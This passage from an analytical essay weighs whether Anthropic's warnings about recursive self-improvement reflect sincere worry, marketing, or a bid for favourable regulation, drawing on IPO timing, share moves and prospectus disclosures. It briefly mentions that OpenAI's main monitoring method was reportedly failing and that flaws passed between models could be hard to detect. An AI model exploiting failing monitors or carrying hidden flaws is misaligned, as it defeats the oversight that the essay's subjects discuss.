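Timing is less revealing than Marcus suggests. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), preparations had reportedly begun by December 2025, and the company sold its shares nearly a year later. New models were also arriving every few weeks, so almost anything Anthropic published in 2026 came close to some commercial event. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, although that doesn't explain why he emphasized self-improvement when he did. His most restrictive proposals came after the IPO, which counts slightly against the marketing explanation, because a company interested only in the sale could have gone quiet by then.

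Actions that hurt a company's business ought to distinguish the explanations better, but the harm is hard to judge. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 in the week before Amodei announced the speed limit and the training delay. They then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh. Investors evidently didn't regard the measures as ruinous, and may have welcomed them. That fits the marketing explanation, but one morning's trading has many possible causes. Anthropic also can't have invented the delay to rescue its share price, because it had already disclosed a training delay in its October prospectus.

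The prospectus also points to a financial pressure that the executives leave out of their arguments. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company in that position can easily afford a six-week delay, but it couldn't afford a long halt unless revenue from its existing models kept growing. Even a sincere leader would therefore have a reason to prefer short delays.

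Disclosure in the prospectus is a poor test of candor, because the law requires companies to tell investors about risks. Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company warned that flaws passed from model to model through recursive self-improvement could be "difficult to detect or remediate". Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, noted that long lists of risks are common. The tone is more informative. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. This is evidence against the idea that its leaders talked about catastrophe to excite investors, since the prospectus was the obvious place to do that, though lawyers may have influenced the tone more than Amodei did.

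A milder version of the marketing explanation remains, in which companies are cautious because caution attracts customers. Amodei told *Fortune* in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor. Under this explanation, a company would still make real safety improvements, but mainly ones its customers could notice. It would be quickest to neglect work on how a model behaves inside the laboratory, before any customer sees it.

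The evidence for the charge of seeking favorable regulation is mixed. Restrictions on chips and copying would hurt Chinese competitors, and one critic quoted by The Executive Brief expected such rules to limit open-source rivals too. But an incumbent seeking protection would normally want a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded companies that complied with it. Amodei opposes both provisions, and in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he recalled publicly fighting a 2025 attempt to block state laws.

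Coxon's account is the strongest evidence against pure marketing. He reported that executives sounded more frightened in private than in public, and marketing would lead them to do the opposite. Disclosures of weaknesses also suggest sincerity. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's main monitoring method was failing, and Anthropic published how little of its research computing power went to safety. Sincere worry therefore probably explains more than the other two explanations do, at least for the people Coxon had in mind. More than one explanation can be true, since a worried executive may still enjoy the publicity and prefer rules that suit his company.

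None of this settles whether the worry is justified. The Internet Governance Project (2026) thought Anthropic had revived an old fear, and pointed out that humans were still around three years after campaigners first asked for a pause. That proves little, because those campaigners were mostly afraid of systems that nobody had built yet. Still, people who sincerely worry about the risk can be wrong about it. Coxon's view is roughly that his former colleagues are right to worry but are behaving badly.

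Seeing how Anthropic acts after a competitor clearly overtakes it would be a better test of its motives. Its voluntary steps have required fairly little sacrifice from a company near the front with plenty of cash. Keeping the waiting period while losing customers to a faster rival would require much more.
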